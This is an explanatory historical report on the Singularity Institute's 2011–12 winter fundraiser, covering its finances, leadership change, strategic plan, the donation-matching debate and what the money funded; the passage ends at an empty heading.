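# The Singularity Institute's 2011 Winter Fundraiser

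## What was the Singularity Institute, and what state was it in at the end of 2011?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that studied the risks of machines more intelligent than people. Its 2011 winter fundraiser ran from 27 December 2011 to 20 February 2012. The institute asked its supporters for $100,000 and received about $143,000. The fundraiser opened a few weeks after a new executive director took over, while he was still reorganizing the institute. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its archive now shows the new name even in posts from 2011.

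### Origins and purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax forms at first gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the institute's term for smarter-than-human AI whose designers have given it safe and beneficial goals. The institute thought this work urgent because a machine better than people at designing AI could improve itself repeatedly, in a rapid "intelligence explosion" that nobody could test beforehand.

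By 2011 the institute described its task more broadly. The mission in its *Strategic Plan* (2011) was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", which leaves open who creates it. The research was mostly mathematics and philosophy. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (December 2011), Luke Muehlhauser described open problems such as how an agent should make decisions when it can rewrite its own decision-making code, and how an AI can keep the same goals while its picture of what the world contains changes.

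Most people learned of the institute through its other activities. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, began at Stanford in 2006 and by 2011 drew about 1,000 people to hear speakers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Norvig, co-author of the leading AI textbook. In 2009 Yudkowsky had also started LessWrong, an online forum on rationality, which had over 100,000 visitors a month. Muehlhauser argued that an AI institute should spend time on rationality because people who must get a problem right before they can run any experiments need to be unusually good at noticing their own biases. Yudkowsky was also writing a Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality, which Muehlhauser credited with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the institute's summer 2011 fundraiser.

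Seven staff members did this work. Muehlhauser ran the institute. Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman did research, though Yudkowsky and Salamon were spending much of their time on a curriculum for rationality training. Amy Willey handled operations and the Summit, Louie Helm handled fundraising and recruitment, and Michael Anissimov handled media. A group of unpaid research associates helped.

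In its strategic plan, the institute called itself the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. This was true only if "dedicated" meant working on nothing else, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a university group with a wider remit, worked on the same risks. Muehlhauser himself said in December that the Oxford group was giving them special emphasis. When Louie Helm presented the winter fundraiser to LessWrong readers, he shared a text with the safer claim that the institute had worked on the problem longer than anybody.

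### Finances

The institute told its supporters in December 2011 that it had roughly $500,000 in the bank and an annual payroll of about $350,000. The October Summit in New York had raised over $300,000. A third of that came from Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, another third from donors who gave at the event or just after it, and the rest from ticket sales. The institute said it had almost enough money to get through the next year if it added no research staff.

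"Almost" looks odd at first, since $500,000 would pay those salaries for 17 months. But salaries were little more than a third of what the institute spent. The fuller picture is in its Form 990s, the yearly returns that American charities file with the tax authorities, which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica has put online. These figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*:

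| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 |
| Program services | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 |
| Sales of assets | $0 | $0 | $332,324 |
| Total revenue | $914,898 | $946,356 | $1,633,946 |
| Expenses | $644,669 | $955,744 | $1,314,099 |
| Surplus or deficit | $270,229 | −$9,388 | $319,847 |
| Net assets at year end | $439,831 | $430,443 | $752,290 |

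Between 2010 and 2011, contributions fell by about 12 percent while expenses rose by nearly half. Income from program services, which in earlier years had come from the Summit, made up for the lost donations, but the higher expenses still turned a comfortable surplus into a small deficit. At the end of December 2011 the institute had total assets of $439,304, about $60,000 less than the "roughly $500,000" reported a few weeks before. Rounding and a month's bills could explain the difference. Either amount was enough for between five and six months of spending at the 2011 rate, although some of that spending, especially on the Summit, was recovered through the income it produced.

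Revenue jumped in 2012, but a fifth of that year's total came from selling assets, very probably the Summit. Singularity University, a separate organization, announced in December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. Without the sale, revenue would have been about $1.3 million, which is still a good year. Donations account for most of the growth.

In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who had never given to the institute, went through its earlier filings to decide whether he should. He found a few large donors rather than the many small ones he had expected. In 2007, three people, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. Reinhart judged the finances sound and decided to donate, but he advised the institute to find more donors and build up a year's reserves. His data stopped at 2009, before the steep rise in spending. At the end of 2011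 the institute had about half the reserve he recommended, and Tallinn's gift around the Summit alone equalled about 15 percent of the year's contributions.

### A new director

Muehlhauser went from outsider to executive director in 2011. In March he was living in Los Angeles and wrote a LessWrong post on how and why the institute should publish in mainstream journals. He assumed he was not special enough to apply even for an unpaid visiting fellowship, but Helm persuaded him to apply over Skype. He moved to the Bay Area in April and began as an intern. That summer the institute invited donors to write "Luke" on their gifts to help pay for hiring him, and at the end of the summer it hired him as a researcher, along with Shulman. In November the board appointed him to the vacant post of executive director.

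The vacancy arose because Michael Vassar, president since 2009, was starting a personalized medicine company. At first Vassar kept his title but gave up his salary, and Muehlhauser said in December that Vassar would continue networking for the institute. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) records that Vassar officially left the presidency in January. Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows program, had already resigned at the end of the summer to pursue his own business.

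One LessWrong user asked whether so much turnover was a reason for concern, and another asked whether it would look bad to have a director who had just been an intern. Muehlhauser replied that the institute put people where they could do the most good, regardless of how long they had been there. He also conceded that the research team "took a hit" when he left it to run the organization. That loss mattered more than appearances because the institute had so few researchers.

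Muehlhauser was franker in a 2012 comment, preserved in the notes to the Timelines chronology. He recalled that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because "I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty". By 2012 he was the director and had cleaned up the institute, so he had some reason to make its earlier state look bad. But directors rarely say this about their own charities, and the institute's published to-do list from the summer of 2011 supports his account.

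### The strategic plan

That list was the institute's first strategic plan, from August 2011. Muehlhauser spent over a hundred hours on it as an intern, working with the whole staff, and the board ratified it. The plan has three core strategies.

1. Solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields. This meant first stating the problems clearly, then recruiting people able to solve them, for instance through universities and mathematics competitions, and estimating how large the risk from AI currently was.
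2. Mobilize people and money. Here the institute put the Summit, LessWrong, a new website, grant applications and better contact with donors. It also wanted closer ties with "optimal philanthropy", the movement for giving where each dollar does the most good, which later took the name effective altruism.
3. Improve the organization itself. The institute promised to publish its tax forms, audited accounts and policies on matters such as conflicts of interest, to grow to five independent board members, and to give every employee a job description and a work log.

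Under its third strategy, the institute wanted lines of credit to smooth out "recurring cash-flow pinches" when it had to make payroll or rent a venue.

The institute set four priorities for 2011 and 2012: public-facing research; outreach, education, and fundraising; organizational effectiveness; and the Summit. Only the first was research, and one reason the institute gave for it was that publications would increase its credibility and so help it raise funds and attract talent.

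The institute's plan had two levels of expansion, depending on funding. Level One assumed steady fundraising. The Summit would keep growing without extra funds, and Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to Friendly AI. The institute would also redesign its website, expand its volunteer program and invite four to eight more research associates. Level One included no new salaried researchers. Level Two assumed that fundraising would grow by $500,000 and stay at that level. The institute would then hire two full-time researchers, run a two-week summer program for olympiad-level students, offer large prizes for solving important problems, host professors on sabbatical and hold workshops.

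The half million dollars the institute needed to reach Level Two was more than half of its total revenue in 2011. The winter fundraiser's $100,000 target was a fifth of the amount needed, so the drive alone could not have moved the institute to Level Two, even if it succeeded every year. Contributions rose by about $342,000 in 2012, which covered most of the amount needed.

Readers mostly welcomed the plan, and it brought in at least one donation. A commenter on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the LessWrong post that announced it, had given $500 in January and had not intended to give again, but sent another $500 after reading about the promised transparency. Others found gaps in the plan. One doubted the prizes, arguing that mathematicians will happily work on a good open problem for free and that the hard part is formulating the problem. The same reader asked why the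 institute meant to spin off its rationality training but keep the Summit. The reply was that the institute might give up the Summit too at some point, as it did sixteen months later.

### The theft of 2009

Some of the promised housekeeping followed a theft. In its Form 990 for 2009, which Timelines quotes, the institute wrote: "Misappropriation of assets, by a contractor, was discovered in November 2009." Based on the same filing, Reinhart put the loss at $118,803, equal to 13 percent of the institute's revenue the following year. Willey, then an intern, uncovered the theft, and the institute hired her as chief compliance officer the next month.

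The amount stolen, $118,000, is not in doubt, but accounts differ on other details. Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) attributes the theft to two former employees, while the filing attributes it to one contractor. A local police log from December 2009 records an arrest over a loss of $51,000, which could mean that the sum was split between two people or that the full extent emerged only later. Muehlhauser once dated the theft to 2010, but the filing and the police log rule that out.

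A commenter in the LessWrong thread *SIAI Fundraising* remembered an email from Vassar in December 2009 about the theft. Anyone who had missed it had little information, and another reader in the thread was still asking how somebody could steal that much money. By July 2012 the institute had won court judgments for the full amount against both people and had recovered several thousand dollars. It had also merged its bank accounts to have fewer to watch, and at least three staff members checked them regularly.

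### The reorganization

Muehlhauser began with communication. Within hours of his appointment, he asked LessWrong users for questions about the institute. He posted video answers on 10 December 2011, and a second round followed on 12 January 2012. The first of a series of monthly reports, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), appeared a few days later. In it he admitted, "We haven't done a good job of communicating our progress to our supporters." Reinhart had asked for regular news of this kind, and the institute now also sent him its 2010 tax return so he could update his study.

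In December, Helm finished a donor database that automatically imported payments from PayPal and Google Checkout, so that the institute could see who its supporters were. Anissimov wrote personal thank-you notes to hundreds of past donors. Also in December, the institute began training a new treasurer, Jesse Liptrap, and started to overhaul its bookkeeping so that it could budget and forecast properly. Helm was still working on the books in January.

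Liptrap was on neither the staff nor the board, which gave the institute a check on its finances that it had lacked. But he was only partly an outsider, since he was a long-time donor and a friend of the institute. Tomer Kagan, the head of the software company Quixey, who joined the board in December, was also only partly an outsider. Muehlhauser described him as a good friend with a wealth of management experience. Kevin Fischer, also from business, joined the board in January.

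The institute kept most of the plan's promises on disclosure, though it was slow to keep some of them. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now includes its tax filings back to 2000 and its policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing, pay and record keeping. The audited accounts took longest, and the first full audit covers 2016. For 2012 through 2015, the institute published an accountant's review, which is less thorough than an audit because the accountant looks for implausible figures without testing the underlying records.

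## How did the fundraiser run, how much did it raise, and was it matched?

The institute originally set a deadline of 20 January for its winter fundraiser to reach the $100,000 goal. It missed that deadline, extended the fundraiser by a month, and raised $143,048.84 in total. About half of the money came in the last two weeks. No large donor appears to have matched it, based on the institute's own publications.

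### The running total

The announcement on the institute's blog, MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011), had a progress bar marked in $25,000 steps and a reminder that this was the last chance to make a tax-deductible gift in 2011. Helm copied the appeal to LessWrong on the opening day, 27 December, under the title *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). Twenty percent of the goal is $20,000, which is a lot for a first day. Either a few early gifts of several thousand dollars or a donation page that went up before the announcement would explain it.

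Muehlhauser gave two more figures in his new monthly reports for MIRI. In the December report, published on 16 January, he wrote that the fundraiser had raised over $40,000 and had $60,000 to go. In the January report, published on 5 February, he wrote that about $30,000 remained. MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) gives the final sum.

| Date | Total so far | Average per day since the previous figure |
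|---|---|---|
| 27 December | about $20,000 | |
| 16 January | over $40,000 | about $1,000 |
| 5 February | about $70,000 | about $1,500 |
| 20 February | $143,048.84 | about $4,900 |

The slow start is a little surprising, because the last days of December are usually the best time of the year to ask Americans for money. In 2010, a quarter of the money that donors gave through the charity evaluator GiveWell's website to its top charities came on 31 December alone, according to a GiveWell post that the LessWrong user multifoliaterose quoted in *Last chance to donate for 2011* (2011). The institute's fundraiser included the 31 December tax deadline in 2011, but took in only about $20,000 between its first day and the middle of January.

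One fairly regular donor wrote under Helm's post that they had received no email about the drive and first heard of it from the post. This donor had happened to give the week before, and gave again. Another reader found no T-shirts or membership tiers on the donation page. A commenter with the email name "kfischer" offered to mail a shirt to anyone who gave $100 or more, but at least one person never got theirs. The commenter was almost certainly Kevin Fischer, who joined the board a few weeks later.

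On 20 January the total was between $40,000 and $70,000, so the fundraiser failed on its original terms. By the 5 February report, the deadline was 20 February. The extension lengthened the drive from 25 days to 56, and about $73,000, or 51 percent of the final total, came in after that report.

Late rushes were normal for the institute. After its summer 2011 fundraiser reached $125,000, a donor commenting on *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success* (2011) remembered the total being under $30,000 about two weeks earlier, and a second donor remembered something similar. If they were right, the summer rush was steeper than the winter one. One of them wondered how much of it followed Yudkowsky's announcement about the release schedule of his Harry Potter story. A reader asked for the same incentive in the winter, but the institute's appeal didn't offer one. The staff were contacting supporters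 directly that winter, which may have helped, and so may the new deadline. One or two large gifts could also account for most of the $73,000.

The completion notice lists 101 donors, so the mean gift was $1,416. A typical donor probably gave much less. If ten people had given $10,000 each, for example, the other 91 would have averaged about $473. Such a split is plausible because Reinhart had found that the institute relied on a few large donors in earlier years. The gifts people mentioned on LessWrong that December ranged from $25 to about $2,000.

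The $143,000 would pay the institute's salaries for just under five months, or all of its expenses at the 2011 rate for less than two months. The institute received roughly $100,000 of it in 2012, about a tenth of its contributions that year.

### Was there a match?

In a matched fundraiser, a large donor promises to add a set amount, usually a dollar, for each dollar that other people give, up to a limit. The institute had run matched fundraisers since at least 2007, when Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported a $400,000 "matching challenge" backed by Peter Thiel. The two fundraisers before this one were also matched.

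The best evidence about whether donations were matched in the winter of 2011 comes from comparing the announcement with the one from the previous summer. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) opens with a promise to match every donation dollar for dollar, tells readers that they can "double your impact", and ends by urging them to take "a better than usual chance" to help. The institute plainly reused this text in December, repeating several of its plans for the coming year, some of them word for word. But the December announcement leaves out the promise of a match and both of the quoted phrases. The phrases came back in 2012, when the institute again had matching donors.

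The copy of the institute's fundraiser page that Helm posted on LessWrong does not mention a match either. Helm had been a matching donor in the summer, so he knew how useful a match would have been. Muehlhauser had an equally good reason to mention one in January, when he told supporters that the fundraiser was $60,000 short, but he did not. In its completion notice, the institute reported a single sum from individual donors, whereas after matched fundraisers it reported both the donations and a total twice as large.

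In these documents, the institute neither mentions a match nor says that there wasn't one. A large donor could have promised one privately, but a match is meant to persuade other people to give, and it can't do that if they don't hear about it. It is therefore much more likely that there was no match. The "Winter Matching Challenge" was a different fundraiser, held in December 2012.

It is harder to tell why the institute went without a match. The summer's backers had put up $125,000, and Tallinn had given about $100,000 around the October Summit. They were the people most likely to offer a match and may have had little left to pledge, but this is a guess.

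### The institute's other fundraisers

The winter fundraiser was the third of five in a row, and the other four all had matching donors. Tallinn and the software entrepreneur Edwin Evans backed the first, and MIRI's notice of its success gives the result. The figures for summer 2011 come from the announcement and from MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012) and *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) cover the following summer, and its *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) and *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) cover the winter after that.

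| Fundraiser | Goal for donations | Matching donors | Donations | Total with match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn–Evans Challenge, 2010–11 | $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | Nineteen backers, among them Evans, Luke Nosek, Quixey, Louie Helm, Kevin Fischer and Guy Srinivasan | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Winter 2011–12 | $100,000 | No known match | $143,049 | $143,049 |
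| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | Tallinn, Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev, Brandon Reinhart | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Winter 2012–13 | $115,000 | Evans, Mihály Bárász, Rob Zahra, Andreev, Jeff Bone, Michael Blume, Srinivasan, Fischer | $115,000 | $230,000 |

The 2011 winter fundraiser raised the least money in total, but excluding matching funds, it raised more than every other drive except the one in summer 2012. It had the lowest goal and offered no donation matching.

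The comparison somewhat favors the unmatched drive. Donors to a matched fundraiser have less reason to give once the matching money runs out, and the institute's reported donations for all four matched drives stop exactly at the limit. The unmatched drive had no such limit and went 43 percent over its goal. It may also have included gifts from wealthy supporters who would have been matching donors in another season, when their money would have appeared only in the last column. The summer 2012 figure may include gifts for rationality training, since donors to that drive could earmark their money for the new Center for Applied Rationality. The table therefore gives some reason to doubt that matching doubled what the institute would have received anyway, but it does not prove that matching was useless.

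The institute also extended the deadline for its winter 2012 drive, from 5 January 2013 to 20 January, even though a match was on offer.

For scale, the institute's successor, MIRI, set a $6 million target for its 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years (MIRI, 2025). The fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from individual supporters, or $3.4 million with a matching grant, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

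### The Holiday Giving Thread

The institute offered no match, but two LessWrong users did. On 23 December, four days before Helm's post, Kaj Sotala promised in *Holiday giving thread* to match gifts to the institute or the Future of Humanity Institute up to 100 euros (about $130). The institute hired Sotala as a researcher in 2012, but he made this offer on his own initiative and with his own money.

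His rules were stricter than those of most matches. A donor had to give before the end of the year and declare that they would not have made the gift without the offer. If someone had planned to give $50 and gave $75 because of the offer, only the extra $25 would be matched.

The user curiousepic then offered to match up to $1,000 on similar terms, for gifts to the institute, GiveWell or SENS, an anti-aging research foundation. Four people took up the offers, and all chose the institute. One gave $25 and another $100, and Sotala and curiousepic each matched both gifts in full. A third began giving $12 a month, which the matchers counted as $144. The fourth, wmorgan, had planned to give $1,000 but gave $1,531, partly because he would be deducting the gift from his taxes for the first time. He got a match for the additional $531.

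The four donors therefore gave $800 that they said they would not have given otherwise, and the matchers added $930 ($800 from curiousepic and $130 from Sotala). No one had claimed the last $200 of curiousepic's offer by 30 December. The $930 was less than 1 percent of what the winter fundraiser raised, and some of it may have reached the institute before the fundraiser began. One donor who already gave $1,000 a month added another $2,000 "due to this matching drive and other incentives", apparently without asking for a match.

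A commenter pointed out that Sotala had asked donors to promise that their gifts depended on his, but had not promised that his gift depended on theirs. If he was going to give the $130 anyway, their gifts would not lead him to give any more. Sotala had already reached his limit when he read this, but he still pledged that he would have kept the money in any "counterfactual or parallel worlds" where too few people responded. His answer was good-humored but hard to believe, because he had written in his first post that he felt he should give to a good cause and only afterwards thought of using the gift to encourage others.

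Curiousepic's matching offer was more likely to have raised extra money for the institute. He had been planning to send more than $1,000 to SENS, so the match probably brought the institute $800 that it would not otherwise have received, and probably cost SENS about the same amount.

### The argument over matching

GiveWell had published an essay on this problem earlier that month. In *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky distinguished illusory, influence and coordination matching. Suppose a wealthy donor offers to match gifts to a charity up to $100,000, and you send $100.

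If the match is illusory, the charity will get the whole $100,000 whatever you do. Your $100 adds $100.

In influence matching, the wealthy donor really will hold back a dollar for every dollar that other people don't give, to persuade them to give. Your $100 then brings the charity $200. But if the donor would otherwise have given their $100 to another charity, your gift has only moved that $100 between charities.

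In coordination matching, a charity needs a specific sum for a specific purpose, say $200,000 for a building, and a wealthy donor agrees to pay half if other people pay the other half. A $100 gift releases the donor's full $100,000 if it completes the other half, and nothing if the appeal falls short. So even with this kind of matching, it is inaccurate to tell donors that each dollar brings in another.

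Karnofsky guessed that most advertised matches were illusory, since illusory matches are the easiest to arrange and donors rarely ask whether a match is real. GiveWell could have run one itself. Several people were planning six-figure gifts to its top charities that year and would almost certainly have agreed to call them matches. GiveWell declined because these donors would all have given anyway, and telling the public otherwise would have felt dishonest.

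He also objected to influence matching, even though the charity does receive extra money in that case. A donor who responds to the match lets somebody else choose the charity and rewards that person for attaching a condition to a gift. Other wealthy donors may then attach conditions to gifts they would once have made without them. He advised donors to pick the best charity and ignore the match.

Vipul Naik, a commenter, objected that the wealthy donor pays for the influence and that small donors benefit from the checking the wealthy donor has done. Karnofsky thought the checking was a separate matter and responded with a harder case, in which a charity that a donor considers at least half as good as their favorite offers a 2:1 influence match. If 2:1 means that the matcher gives two dollars for each of the donor's, then giving one dollar to that charity does as much good as giving at least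 $1.50 to the favorite. He granted that such cases offered short-term leverage, but thought that the bad incentives might outweigh it and that a donor could seldom be sure the leverage was real.

The institute's own matches look doubtful by Karnofsky's standard. Helm was on its staff when he helped back the summer 2011 drive. Fischer and Kagan were on its board when they backed later ones, and Bárász was a research associate. People this close to an organization usually want it to have their money. All four matched drives in the table reached their limits, so nobody saw what the backers would have done with leftover money.

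Small gifts still helped the institute accept large ones. An American public charity has to show that enough of its support comes from the general public, and only part of a very large gift counts toward that test, while small gifts count in full.

Guy Srinivasan, one of the summer's nineteen backers, had tried to make his matching gift actually depend on what others gave. His share was $1,100, a little under 1 percent of the matching fund. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, he explained that he had declared that "any leftover goes to partying". Under this plan, which he described as non-binding, if the summer drive reached only 80 percent of its goal, he would give 80 percent of his money and spend the rest on a party he would not otherwise have held. He asked Karnofsky whether GiveWell's large donors might do something similar, though he admitted to a lingering feeling that it was "somewhat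 like extortion".

Karnofsky agreed that it sounded like extortion, and he preferred to commit to ignoring such offers. If enough donors did the same, Srinivasan would gain nothing by threatening to spend the money on a party, and would presumably give it to the charity. Karnofsky admitted that this was a judgment call between long-run incentives and short-run leverage. He connected it with Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory. Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about how to choose when somebody has already predicted your choice and acted on the prediction. Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's proposal for handling such cases, and the institute had published a paper on it the year before.

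Whether "extortion" is fair depends on what the matcher would do if the offer couldn't influence anyone else. Two people might each prefer keeping $100 to the institute getting $100, but be willing to give up $100 for the institute to get $200. Neither will give alone. A match lets both of them give, and both are happier with the result, so this is an honest trade. Srinivasan's case was closer to a threat. By his own account, he did not want the party for its own sake. He had invented it to make the condition believable.

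In another comment on the essay, Brian Slesinsky pointed out that Kickstarter backers are in effect all matching one another, because nobody pays until a project reaches its goal. He warned of an imitation in which a charity announces a goal that isn't for any specific purpose and keeps the money as it comes in. Karnofsky agreed. The winter fundraiser was partly like this. The institute named some purposes but didn't say how much any of them would cost, and it didn't promise to return donations if the total fell short of $100,000. A $100 donation in January added $100 to the institute's funds, and would have done so even if the drive had missed its goal.

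## What was the money for, and what was delivered?

The institute named three uses for the money: a redesigned website, new research papers, and "a bigger and better Singularity Summit 2012 in San Francisco". It produced all three in 2012, although the website was about three months late. The announcement also listed six plans for the coming year. The institute carried out three and part of a fourth, and did little about the other two.

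MIRI had already presented all six to its summer 2011 donors, although one had since shrunk from several "well-researched documents" on philanthropy to one.

| Use or plan | Outcome |
|---|---|
| New research papers | Eleven publications in 2012, by the institute's count |
| Singularity Summit in San Francisco | Took place on 13–14 October 2012; the institute sold the Summit in December |
| Simpler website with planning and policy documents | Due by the end of March 2012; went live in the second half of June |
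| Document of open research problems | Muehlhauser wrote a preliminary list in December 2011; a fuller series by Yudkowsky was still to come a year later |
| More research associates | Eight joined during 2012 |
| Document arguing that reducing existential risk (threats to human survival) is optimal philanthropy | Not among the institute's listed results for 2012 |
| Targeted grants and an affinity credit card | The institute put off applying for grants; the card already existed |

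### The website

Work on the website began before the fundraiser. By the end of December, Anissimov and Muehlhauser had been through several versions of the design and a designer was programming the site. The project then stalled, and Anissimov was still working on it according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012), *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012). The May report came out on 16 June, and Timelines dates the switch to the new address, singularity.org, to between that day and 28 June.

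In its July newsletter, MIRI (2012) told supporters that staff had moved most of the research papers into a cleaner template and checked every reference by hand. The site also had the promised transparency page.

A less useful part of the site had short articles on emerging technologies, such as brain–computer interfaces and regenerative medicine, for people who clicked on the institute's Google advertisements. Google was donating $40,000 worth of advertising a month, up from $10,000 before December 2011, and the advertisements needed pages to link to. In the LessWrong thread *SI/MIRI's emerging tech summaries*, a commenter who was evidently on the staff called the articles an experiment that had "mostly failed".

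The site lasted about eight months. The institute sold the singularity.org address along with the Summit and moved to intelligence.org in February 2013. According to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), the new design reflected a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. The institute kept the transparency page on the new site.

### The Summit and its sale

Planning for the 2012 Summit started much earlier than it had for the previous one. Preparations for the October 2011 Summit had effectively begun that May, too late to get some of the speakers the institute wanted. Amy Willey was working on the 2012 Summit by December, and by mid-January ten speakers had confirmed, including Kurzweil, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the animal scientist Temple Grandin. Muehlhauser also promised a larger budget and more professional help. Willey was making arrangements for a possible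 European Summit in 2012 as well. An attempt to hold one in early 2011 had failed for lack of financing.

The event took place at the Nob Hill Masonic Center, and a two-day ticket cost $635 in early August. Most of the famous speakers came from outside AI, but Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute presented research he had done with Sotala on predictions about AI. In its list of results for the year, MIRI (2012) named some of the speakers but gave no attendance figure. It had reported more than 900 people for 2011, so it is unclear whether the 2012 Summit was really "bigger".

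It is also unclear why the Summit needed donations. Singularity Institute staff had written in the strategic plan that the Summit could continue to grow "without additional funds", and a donor commenting on Louie Helm's LessWrong post said that it usually broke even or made a little money. Donations may have helped with costs due months before ticket income arrived, since the institute had named renting event spaces as a cause of its cash-flow problems.

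On 6 December 2012, less than eight weeks after the event, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit. Singularity University was a Silicon Valley organization, co-founded by Kurzweil, that ran courses on fast-moving technologies. It also bought the Singularity Institute's brand and web address, so the institute had to find a new name. The two organizations planned to produce some later Summits together, but according to Timelines, Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form.

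Muehlhauser explained the sale in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, and its community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers if the institute could afford to hire them. Most of the proceeds went into a fund for a Friendly AI team, separate from the money for daily operations. If winter donors' money made the Summit more valuable, some of it indirectly supported mathematical research.

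But selling the Summit worked against one of the six plans, which was to diversify funding. The Summit had been the institute's main source of income other than donations, so by the end of the year the institute was set to depend on donors more heavily than before.

### Research papers

The institute counted 11 new research publications in 2012. Muehlhauser wrote in August that it had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined. Many of these were still forthcoming, and publishers delayed several until 2013. The final number of peer-reviewed publications for 2012 was eight, against five between 2000 and 2011, so his claim held up if it included papers by the unpaid research associates. The institute's own research staff published four, the same number as in all earlier years combined. Sotala wrote or co-wrote three of those four, and the institute did not hire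 him as a research fellow until late in the year.

Any one-year count of publications is misleading because academic publishing is slow. In the fundraiser announcement, the institute said that in 2011 it had written three chapters for a Springer book on the singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon were still writing a chapter for that book in January 2012. They released a draft in February, and the book came out in April 2013.

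At least one of the 2012 papers had a serious error. Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI and treated 95 of them as predictions of when it would arrive. They reported that many of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years away, in the 1950s as much as in the 2000s, and that experts' predictions did not differ distinctly from other people's. According to a note now above the newsletter's summary, these findings are based on an error in the dataset, which researchers at the institute had assembled.

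The institute also paid outsiders to do research. In February 2012, the month the fundraiser ended, it gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write a paper on timeless decision theory. The payment was equal to 14 percent of what the fundraiser raised, and it is one of the few research expenses from that winter for which a figure was published.

### The open problems

The institute wanted a document of open problems to show outsiders what there was to work on. It had a version almost at once, in December 2011, when Muehlhauser wrote a long LessWrong post. *So You Want to Save the World* sorts the problems into safe designs for AI, safe goals for AI, and strategy.

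One item in the post is the "5-and-10 problem", in which an agent must choose between $5 and $10 and knows that it always takes the larger amount. It reasons that if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be the larger amount, so it takes the $5. A person can see that this reasoning is wrong, but it is harder to write rules that let an agent reason about its own decisions without making the same mistake. Muehlhauser had trouble even stating the problem, and a commenter pointed out that he had first described a different one.

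Muehlhauser had warned readers that the list was "very preliminary" and that defining each problem was part of the problem. Six months later he was more critical. He wrote in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) that the earlier post covered broad categories of questions without explaining the technical research agenda, and that the institute had not explained much of that agenda anywhere. He thought much of the agenda should stay secret, for the same reason that one might keep the DNA of an artificial virus secret, but the rest was safe to share.

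Under the proposal, Yudkowsky would spend a month writing a series of posts on the problems, and a team of about ten would then turn them into an academic document. Muehlhauser estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own, and $40,000 for other people's work. The winter fundraiser had raised more than three times that sum, so Yudkowsky's limited time was probably a bigger obstacle than money. He had been busy with rationality training and was only then planning to return to AI research.

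The series on open problems was repeatedly delayed. In July Muehlhauser expected the first posts in late August, and in late September a reader asked whether the series was still coming. By December Yudkowsky had published 12 posts in a different series, on the theory of knowledge, which the institute described as a precursor. The institute still listed the open problems series among its plans for the coming months. In April 2013 MIRI released a 93-page report by Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which explains only one of the problems.

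A generous reader could count the promise as kept, because in December 2011 the institute promised a document on problems in "Singularity Research", and Muehlhauser's post is such a document. The July 2011 version of the promise had specified "Friendly AI", which is narrower and more technical. MIRI (2012) counted the promise as kept in its July 2012 appeal, a few weeks after Muehlhauser had explained in his own proposal why the post wasn't enough.

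### Research associates

This was the plan the institute most clearly fulfilled. It had seven research associates when the fundraiser began. In January 2012 it announced four more: Paul Christiano, Tyrrell McAllister, János Kramár and Mihály Bárász. Sotala had joined them by April. In December the institute listed four associates as new, but it had already announced one of them, Bárász, in January. The other three were Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff and Bill Hibbard, which made eight new associates for the year. The strategic plan had aimed for four to eight.

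Some of them soon did useful work. Christiano, Bárász and Herreshoff spent a week in November with Yudkowsky on one mathematical problem in Friendly AI. The institute ran this workshop mainly to find out how large a research team should be and whether the problem was tractable, and thought a significant result unlikely. The four participants believed they had got one and estimated that it was worth one to three papers, though they had not yet published the work. The workshop was closer to the institute's stated purpose than most of what it did that year.

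The associates were also cheap, since the institute did not pay them salaries.

### Philanthropy, grants and a credit card

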